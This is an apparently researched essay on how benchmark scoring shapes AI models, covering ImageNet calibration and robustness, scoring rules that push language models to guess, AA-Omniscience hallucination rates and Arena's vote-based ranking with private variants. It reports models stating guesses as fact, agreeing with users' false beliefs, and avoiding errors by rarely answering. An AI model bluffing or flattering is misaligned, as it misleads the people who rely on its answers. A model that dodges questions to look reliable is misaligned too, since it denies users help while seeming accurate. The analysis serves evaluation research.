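| DenseNet-161 | Guo and colleagues | Overconfident | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Vision Transformer | Hekler and colleagues | Overconfident | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt | Hekler and colleagues | Underconfident | 9.4% | 1.6% |

The constant that suits ordinary photographs in temperature scaling may not suit other images. On heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling increased the ECE of another new network, EVA, by 3.4 points.

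### Why the direction changed

Calibration got worse, then better, then worse in the opposite direction, probably because each generation of models gained accuracy by different means, which had different side effects. The goal alone can't explain these changes, because it was accuracy throughout. In terms of correlated response, the correlation between accuracy and calibration depended on which techniques were available at the time.

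It is less clear which techniques mattered. Minderer and colleagues largely ruled out the amount of training data. Versions of one network trained on 1.3 million, 13 million and 300 million images had expected calibration errors of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% after temperature scaling. Model size didn't explain the differences in calibration between model families either, so they suspected the architecture.

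Hekler and colleagues found evidence that training is a more likely cause than architecture. On ImageNet, corrupting the images made the newer networks less accurate but reduced their ECE, because corruption tends to make networks overconfident, which offset some of their underconfidence. After further training on photographs of skin lesions, the same designs showed the usual pattern, with corruption increasing both classification error and ECE. If the architecture were responsible for the unusual behaviour on ImageNet, that behaviour should have persisted. But Hekler and colleagues did not vary the possible causes separately, so they could not identify which one was responsible.

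Label smoothing probably contributes to underconfidence. Ordinary training treats the correct class as 100% certain. Label smoothing lowers this target to, say, 90% and spreads the rest over all the classes, which often improves accuracy a little. In the 2021 study, the only strongly underconfident model family was also the only one trained with label smoothing.

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained networks from scratch, varying only the amount of label smoothing. They then let each network reject the images it was least sure about and measured its error rate on the rest. With no rejections, smoothing slightly reduced the error rate. As the networks rejected more images, those trained with smoothing soon had higher error rates than those trained without it. To keep the error rate on accepted images down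 to 1%, the smoothed networks had to reject nearly every image.

This happens because smoothing lowers confidence more when an answer is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, which makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Xia and colleagues largely undid the damage by rescaling the network's outputs after training. They note that smoothing is so common on ImageNet that papers sometimes don't mention using it, and that popular model collections use recipes tuned for top-1 accuracy. Their study is the clearest causal evidence from ImageNet that a technique adopted for the score harmed a property the score left out.

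Minderer and colleagues calculated the total penalty for errors and rejected answers in pairs of models, one more accurate and the other better calibrated. The more accurate model usually had the lower penalty unless users rejected a very large share of its answers. The accuracy ranking would have been a good guide for someone who can tolerate a moderate number of errors, but it could have been a poor one for someone who needs an error rate of 1%.

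Other kinds of vision model still tend to be overconfident. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) covers seven models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images. They were overconfident wherever their calibration could be checked, especially where they were most confident. In a further test, the part of a model that estimates confidence was well calibrated on its training images but overconfident on new ones, which resembles the mechanism proposed in 2017.

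Models that combine vision and language can also state their confidence in words. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most models without special training in visual reasoning had ECEs above 25% in most settings. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found that more accurate models almost always had lower ECEs (rank correlation −0.96). If every model claims to be about 95% sure, ECE falls automatically as accuracy rises, so the more accurate models were not necessarily better judges of their own answers.

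### The same models on new photographs

A decade of competition could also have made the accuracy score meaningless. Most ImageNet papers used the same images both to develop models and to report results, so researchers may have been adapting their models to the quirks of those images.

Recht and colleagues checked this by building a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They followed the original procedure closely, taking pictures from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and asking crowd workers to confirm the labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking hardly changed:

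| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A model's accuracy on the new test images was roughly 1.11 times its accuracy on the old ones, minus 20.2 points, so a 10-point lead on the old images became a lead of about 11 points on the new ones. Later models tended to lose slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier models did. If the field had been adapting to the old test set, the later models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. The same pattern was stronger on CIFAR-10, where each point gained on the old images was worth about 1.7 on the new ones.

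The fall in accuracy seems to have come mainly from harder photographs. The researchers recorded how many crowd workers agreed that each picture showed its class. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points on a test set they had tried to match to the original images' level of agreement. When they instead chose the pictures with the most agreement, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original images.

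In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that an effect much like the winner's curse had skewed the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so some of the new pictures reached the required level of agreement by luck. When 40 workers judged each picture, average agreement was 80.7% for the new set and 85.2% for the original. After correcting for this, they could explain all but 3.6 points of the drop in accuracy, with a margin of error of 1.5 points.

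Results on the new test set can't rule out every kind of overfitting. Recht and colleagues note that the ranking would look the same if adaptation had lowered every model's accuracy by the same number of points. Even so, these results are the best evidence that competing on one score can produce real improvement, because years of work on ImageNet accuracy produced models that were better at recognising new photographs. Only small leads proved unreliable, such as PNASNet's 0.4-point lead over NASNet-A, which disappeared on the new test set.

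Recht and colleagues suggest that the field may have avoided overfitting because researchers trained similar networks on the same images, which limited how far they could tailor a model to the test. Developers of language models choose their own training data and may include test questions by accident, so they are less protected from overfitting.

### Equal accuracy, different robustness

A ranking that stays the same on new photographs may still poorly predict accuracy on blurred or pixelated ones. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of the same network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images (standard deviation 0.1 points) and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones (standard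 deviation 2.4 points). Two copies would therefore typically differ by nearly three points on the pixelated images. The standard deviation was smaller for images with altered contrast (0.8 points) or brightness (0.3 points).

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data similar to their training data but may behave differently on other kinds of data. The small differences in ordinary test score among the 50 copies were about what chance would produce if all the copies were equally good, and they showed no clear relationship with accuracy on corrupted images. Picking the top scorer is therefore no better than picking a copy at random if the goal is accuracy on pixelated images. A larger test set of ordinary photographs wouldn't help, because the copies are about equally good at those, so the copies have to be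 tested on pixelated images.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random starting point of the final training stage. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on images from the four types of camera used in training, but clearly different calibration on images from a fifth type. The usual test could not have shown a hospital with the fifth camera which copy to trust. The researchers recommend testing directly for the behaviour an application needs, and their results suggest that choosing models this way need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

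More recent surveys of vision models find that robustness often improves with accuracy, but not reliably. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured nine properties of 326 ImageNet models. More accurate models tended to cope better with unfamiliar styles, such as sketches, and with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image meant to cause mistakes. Accuracy is probably only weakly related to calibration, because the paper links it to lower calibration error in one passage but leaves it out of the list of significant correlates in another.

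Across the whole field, a more accurate model was likely to be more robust to adversarial attacks, but this pattern reverses between versions of the same design. Hesse and colleagues compared 11 ordinary models with versions also trained on attacked images. This training raised robustness, measured as accuracy under attack relative to normal accuracy, from 0.12 to 0.52. It also lowered normal accuracy from 82% to 74%, so a developer who chose the more accurate version would have got the less robust one.

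Another comparison involved 19 models and a set of modern training recipes. The longest recipe raised accuracy from 79% to 80%, a statistically insignificant gain, and improved calibration and robustness to attack. But accuracy on corrupted images, again relative to normal accuracy, fell from 0.50 to 0.06. A drop that large is surprising for such widely used recipes and is worth confirming independently. If it is right, one model can be fairly dependable on corrupted images while another, a point away in the ranking, is almost useless on them.

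Architecture can also affect robustness. *CNS-Bench* (2025) makes images gradually harder by adding effects such as a cartoon style, and found that VMamba, a newer architecture, was more robust than others with similar ImageNet accuracy.

A single average robustness score can also hide differences between classes of object. *GF-Score* (2026) reports that these differences tend to be larger in models with higher average robustness to attack. Two of its ImageNet models had positive overall scores but zero guaranteed robustness for at least one class.

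## Question answering graded on accuracy, and the habit of guessing

An ImageNet classifier has to name a class for every photograph, but a chatbot can respond "I don't know." Most popular tests give no credit for that response, so a developer that wants a high score has a reason to train its model to guess. For years, the hallucination rate went unreported. In January 2026 it became part of a widely quoted headline score, so we can compare models from before and after the change.

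### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero. For example, a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being a stranger's birthday. On a test of 1,000 strangers' birthdays, a model that guesses will get about three right and 997 wrong, and it will outscore a model that always answers "I don't know".

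A penalty for errors changes this. If each wrong answer costs *L* points, a guess earns on average

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold *t* is 0.75. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points and should abstain. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

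Giving credit for abstaining works as well as penalizing wrong answers. A test could award 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by 4 gives a penalty scheme of 1, 0 and −3, so both schemes rank models in the same order.

The rule helps only a model that can estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. A model that gives its answers 80% confidence but is right 60% of the time will answer and lose 0.6 points per question on average. A penalty therefore rewards good calibration as well as caution.

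Examiners have long penalized people for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) mentions India's JEE and NEET exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates usually know the rule before they start, so they can decide how sure they need to be to answer a question.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues published a revised version of that preprint in Nature in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that grading by accuracy helps explain why chatbots still present guesses as fact. In June 2025, they checked how the ten benchmarks on four well-known leaderboards scored the answer "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

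The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. But Google and OpenAI feature many of the same tests when they present new models. Less prominent leaderboards include exceptions, such as the social-bias test BBQ, where "I don't know" is often the correct answer, for example when the question is which of two people running from an explosion planted the bomb.

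Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration error, much as researchers do for ImageNet models. Kalai and colleagues don't consider this a measure of hallucination, because a model could answer every question falsely with 0% confidence and have a calibration error of zero. They also doubt that a separate hallucination test would change much while the main benchmarks still penalise abstention, so they want to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

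### Telling knowledge from boldness

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran it on two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the later GPT-5 mini, first as usual and then with an added instruction to always make a best guess. The last column of the table gives the hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience defines it.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate |
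|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini, ordinary | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 99% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98% |

With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher on accuracy than the other model but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of about 0.08 points per wrong answer (4.6/56) would make the two models tie, and any larger penalty would put the other model ahead. o4-mini is therefore the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good.

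When both models had to guess, GPT-5 mini scored 1.6 points higher than o4-mini. So o4-mini led on the ordinary test because it guessed more readily, not because it knew more. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini anyway, so the incentive to guess evidently doesn't stop every developer from releasing a more cautious model.

### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it includes the scoring rule, so that the model can take the penalty for an error into account. Their main experiment tests whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. With this method, the model answers the question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree.

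They tested the method on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time. Each table cell gives the result without the method, then with it. The wrong-answer column was calculated by subtraction from the paper's published scores, so it could be off by a point.

| Model | Right, no rubric | Wrong, no rubric | Score, stated penalty 0 | Score, stated penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
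| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On the ordinary test, the method eliminated about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three models and a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. But accuracy fell for all four, so a lab that cares about its accuracy ranking would reject the method. When the test stated a penalty for wrong answers, the method improved every score.

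The small gains at a penalty of zero come from a substitute method. The instructions at that setting tell the model never to abstain, so the researchers had it pick the better of its two answers instead. A penalty of 1 favours the original method even if the model isn't told about it. GPT-5's score under an unstated penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28, so the penalty itself accounts for most of the change in incentive. Stating the penalty also keeps a model from losing accuracy by being cautious when wrong answers carry no penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right on the ordinary test and 46% when told to guess.

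The models became more cautious when they knew the penalty for errors, but not cautious enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by not answering. Nobody trained a model on open-rubric questions in this experiment. It shows the direction of the incentive, but not whether developers would follow it.

### Hallucination before any leaderboard

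The Nature paper also contains an argument about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This argument does not depend on scores or leaderboards.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" treats a language model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and false otherwise. The classifier is tested on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of false statements a model generates is at least about twice the share of test statements the classifier gets wrong. The factor of two arises because false statements make up only half of the test. The result includes a correction for poor calibration, which should be small after pretraining because the usual training objective pushes a model towards good calibration.

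A good model can sort correct spellings from misspellings because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if one never appears in the training text, no classifier can tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, and a calibrated model will sometimes make one up. In a simplified setting, the researchers show that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training data.

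Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. The argument about grading concerns this later stage and the choice of which model to release. A new scoring rule could change how often a finished model states a guess as fact, but it would not change what pretraining produces.

OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, reproduced in the preprint, suggest that the later stage of training can worsen calibration. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This fits the argument about grading, but the plots do not show what caused the change.

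### Objections and limits

Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI during the research or before it. Their argument shifts some of the blame for hallucinations from the companies that train models to the people who design tests, which is convenient for OpenAI. That is a reason to look closely at the paper, but not a strong reason to reject it, because anyone can check the algebra and the list of benchmarks, and the code for the experiments is public.

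Grading may not be the main cause of bluffing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that benchmarks reward guessing but points to human raters in training, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. If so, models would still learn to sound sure even if every benchmark penalized wrong answers.

The same paper argues that some hallucination is unavoidable. The 2025 preprint rejects this with a deliberately trivial counterexample, a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are compatible if the first applies only to models that try to answer every question.

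Another difficulty is that the right penalty depends on the task. The preprint recommends stating a threshold in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench. But *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of its own hallucination test, distinguishes facts, which a model should never make up, from work such as coding a new feature, where an attempt that might fail is still useful. A failed repair does little harm if the programmer's tests catch it, so a heavy penalty for one could discourage useful attempts.

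Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be, so questions without a stated confidence threshold are more realistic than questions with one. A model that follows a stated threshold perfectly could still answer with too much or too little caution when a user asks about a drug dose without giving a threshold. The paper's scoring also has categories only for right, wrong and no answer, not for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1987, but check".

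### AA-Omniscience at its launch

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 in response to the same problem. In its announcement, the company blamed major benchmarks for encouraging models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software, which an AI agent based on GPT-5 wrote from authoritative sources. Models answer without web search and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

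The main score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore answered about half of all the questions incorrectly, even though it was invited to abstain. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got only 16% right and had a hallucination rate of 26%.

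General capability was a poor guide to reliability. Jackson and colleagues compared the results with the company's Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten tests of reasoning, coding and other skills. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index but hallucinated a lot. Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model, trailed the leading models in general ability but was among the best on AA-Omniscience. The paper gives a chart and examples like these, but no correlation. Larger models knew more but didn't consistently hallucinate less.

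If capability and hallucination are nearly unrelated across the industry, choosing models for their capability should not have raised hallucination rates much. Training that rewards an attempt at every question is a likelier cause of the high rates, although the data can't rule out that capability and hallucination are related among versions of a single model.

### Hallucination joins the headline score

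In January 2026 Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to the Intelligence Index. According to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the test by June made up 8% of the index, and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) made up 4%. Since September they have made up 10% and 5%.

Because accuracy has twice the weight, the index might seem to favour guessing. It doesn't, at least for these questions. Suppose that a model has answered 50 questions in 100 correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 25, so that its hallucination rate is 25/50. It now guesses on one of the 25 instead:

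- If the guess is wrong, the hallucination rate rises from 50% to 52%, and the model loses 0.1 index points.
- If the guess is right, the model gains 0.1 points for accuracy but loses about 0.05, because its 25 errors are now a larger share of the 49 responses that were not correct.

A wrong guess loses about twice as many points as a right one gains, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than about 67% sure. For this model, that threshold is stricter than the 50% in AA-Omniscience's own main score. Other parts of the index still reward guessing. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam with a weight of 10%, gives no points for abstaining.

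The number of points involved is small but can decide which model comes first. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model had tied Anthropic's at 53 points, 6 more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model's hallucination rate was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%. At a weight of 5%, that fall is worth about 2 points, a third of the improvement, and without it OpenAI would have been in second place.

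### Hallucination rates by developer

The figures below come from different months and from two versions of the test.

| Developer | Model | Date of figure | Version | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1 | 88% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 1 | 91% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 1 | 50% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Late 2026 | 1.1 | 11% |
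| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Late 2026 | 1.1 | 4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | November 2025 | 1 | 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | December 2025 | 1 | 51% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1 | 86% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 1 | 92% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1 | 51% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 1 | 48% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 1 | 58% |
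| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Late 2026 | 1.1 | About 69% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | November 2025 | 1 | 64% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 1 | 17% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 1 | 81% |

The December figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek come from a blog, Mr Branding (2025), whose numbers agree with those of Jackson and colleagues where the two overlap. They give a starting point for DeepSeek but no trend. The 86% for GPT-5.5 is calculated from its April 2026 results, when it led Artificial Analysis's accuracy ranking with 57% and had an index score of 20. It must therefore have answered 37% of the questions wrongly, which is 86% of the 43% it did not answer correctly.

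Google's first big reduction in wrong answers barely affected accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) puts the new model's accuracy at 53%, about the same as before, while wrong answers fell from roughly 41% of all questions to 24%. Either nearly all the guesses the new model stopped making would have been wrong, or it had learned enough new facts to make up for the lucky guesses it lost. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and its hallucination rate was 41 points lower. As with temperature scaling on ImageNet, the neglected property could be improved greatly with little or no loss in the score.

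Artificial Analysis warns that scores from versions 1 and 1.1 of the test are not directly comparable. In October 2026 it cut the test to 3,000 questions for version 1.1. It dropped the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Most models got a lower main score on version 1.1.

Artificial Analysis has also twice changed the model that grades the answers. After the second change, in August, it reported that most models' scores on its Intelligence Index had moved by less than a point (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That is only mildly reassuring, because the hallucination component had a weight of 4% at the time, so a shift of 10 percentage points in it would have moved the index by 0.4 points.

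However, the new questions probably don't explain Google's fall to 11% and 4%, because they didn't help Anthropic's best-known model. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a main score of 46. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest main score, 54, but its accuracy works out to about 59%, so a ranking by accuracy alone would place it well behind Fable 5.1.

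Gemini 4 Argon's 4% looks better still, but its main score was at most 46, so its accuracy was at most about 48%. It gave fewer wrong answers and fewer right answers than Carbon.

### Whether reporting caused the fall

Google's timing fits a response to the new score, though if Google was reacting to anything, it was more likely the test's launch than its inclusion in the Intelligence Index. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives Gemini 3 Pro the same 88% hallucination rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* then drew attention to the 91% rate of Gemini 3 Flash, released in December. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February, and Google gave Artificial Analysis access to it before the release. Hallucination had begun to count towards the Index only a few weeks before, which is very little time to retrain a model. The test had launched three months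 before the release, and Google may have started on the problem even earlier.

OpenAI had certainly begun to reduce wrong answers before AA-Omniscience came out, so at least this improvement owed nothing to the benchmark. GPT-5.1, released the week before, was one of the three models that scored above zero, which means it gave more right answers than wrong ones. Since no model had more than 39% accuracy, GPT-5.1 must have answered fewer than 39% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was therefore below 39/61, or 64%, compared with 81% for GPT-5. The Decoder attributes the 81% to GPT-5.1, which can't be right. OpenAI's researchers had also published their preprint on guessing in September.

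OpenAI's later models are harder to reconcile with the simple idea that developers reduce hallucination once the rate is published. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had hallucination rates of 86% and 92%, higher than GPT-5's, although hallucination had by then become part of the index. GPT-5.5 was also the most accurate model on the test. For most of 2026, OpenAI either didn't notice the incentive or had better ways to gain points. Anthropic started with some of the lowest rates, and its top model is now at around 69%. Some of that increase may come from the new questions, but it gives no sign that Anthropic responded to the incentive.

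OpenAI's clearest fall in hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, from 92% to 51%, came in September 2026, when its launch material also included a hallucination rate. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) documents that the announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave this rate as 4.2%, and a few hours later as 2%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. The 2% evidently measures something different from the 51%, and outsiders cannot tell from the percentages alone which is closer to what users experience. Astra hallucinates less than its predecessor on both measures, so the improvement is not confined to the questions in AA-Omniscience.

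A lower hallucination rate may still depend on the prompt. AA-Omniscience includes an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, and a model could lower its rate just by following that instruction more closely. GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose from 25% to 98% when the researchers told it to guess. A good test would compare the same models over time on questions that neither invite nor forbid abstention and that don't count towards any ranking. Without such a test, the record supports at most the conclusion that reporting probably encouraged work some developers had already begun.

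Rewarding a low hallucination rate also has a weakness, because a model can achieve one by rarely answering. In September 2026, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of all the models that Artificial Analysis had tested, at 1%. With a rate that low, nearly everything it didn't get right must have been an abstention or a partial answer. Jackson and colleagues noted at the launch that a model that refused every question would have scored zero on their main measure and come fourth out of 36. The model that answered least often still attempted 42% of the questions. At the index's current weights, refusing every question would earn 5 of the 15 points available for AA-Omniscience, while GPT-5.5's results from April would earn about 6.4.

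## Chatbots ranked by human votes

AA-Omniscience can penalise a wrong answer because its makers know the right one. Arena has no answer key and ranks models by its visitors' preferences, so a model's honesty or caution affects its rank only if voters notice it and care about it.

### From votes to a rating

The simplest way to rank models by votes would be to count how often each one wins, but that favours models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and games. It gives each chatbot a strength *β*. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, write the probability that model *i* beats model *j* as

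P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*β*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ)).

Arena picks the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. It then converts these strengths to the Elo scale by multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adding a constant.

Suppose model A has 1,400 points and model B has 1,300. The difference in strength is 100/174, or about 0.58, and e^(−0.58) is about 0.56. Model A should win 1/1.56 of their battles, or 64%. If model C has 1,200 points, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models without pairing each with every other.

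After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points, so two models a few points apart could easily be in the wrong order.

The method also assumes that the contest stays the same, but the prompts and the participating models change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, and models that had left by then kept ratings from the older mix. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models were getting almost no battles in the spring of 2025, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. They also simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. When one model dropped out halfway, just as the second kind of task became common, the final ranking changed.

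### What a voter can see

Voters see two replies to their own question, without the models' names. They can judge whether each reply is clear, complete and pleasant to read, and they can catch mistakes on subjects they know. They can also continue the conversation, but few seem to do so for long. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, around 70% of votes were the first of their session.

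Several of the properties that matter most don't show up in a single exchange. Calibration can only be measured across many answers. To detect sycophancy, someone has to know the right answer, or ask the same question with and without a hint about what the user believes. Suppose a user thinks that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. If one model agrees and the other says it contains hydrogen instead, the user learns only that the models disagree, and may well vote for the one that agrees with them. Most voters also can't tell whether working code has a security hole, or whether the model would help a criminal who phrased a request cleverly. Voters do see refusals, but a user whose request was just refused is not the best judge of whether the refusal was right.

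Even errors that a careful reader could find may do little to lower a model's rating. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The researchers then tried rating several qualities separately, including accuracy, instead of asking for one overall verdict. This made language models much better at judging factual accuracy but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments. A plausible reason is that people can't score an error they haven't noticed, even when asked to rate accuracy separately.

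The score also leaves out whatever voters don't think to ask about. According to Singh and colleagues, Arena's users are disproportionately software developers, and a released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so voters couldn't test how well a model reads a long report.

### Private variants

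Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. By April 2025, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release evaluations (Arena, 2025). It published a score only for the version the developer later released, so a developer could enter many variants, see which one voters liked best, and never disclose the rest.

To find out how common this was, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. From the answers, they counted 27 models from Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found another 16 Meta models on Arena's leaderboard for images, and no private models from academic labs. These counts are approximate because chatbots sometimes misidentify their developer. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one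 of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

In their simulation, a developer that tested 20 variants and kept the best scored about 50 points higher than one that submitted a single model. They also tested multiple submissions on Arena. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger one scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within the margin of error, as expected. The 38-point gap between the different versions is a little over twice its standard error (if the published margins are 95% intervals), so it is probably at least partly real.

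Arena's operators disputed much of this. Arena replied that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models of its own. In Arena's own simulation, 50 tests with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of around 11 points, which it said fresh votes after release would shrink towards zero. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, objects that the 100-point gain in one version of the researchers' simulation depended entirely on how much the researchers had assumed the variants differed.

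Singh and colleagues and Arena's operators nearly agree on how much luck alone can raise a score. Singh and colleagues calculate that choosing the best of 50 identical variants would add 17.7 points, but their approximation overestimates the gain for samples of this size. The exact expected maximum is about 14 points, close to Arena's 11. The larger figures come from variants that differ in how much voters like them. The operators see no harm in that part of the gain, because they consider helping developers find their best model to be the purpose of a benchmark.

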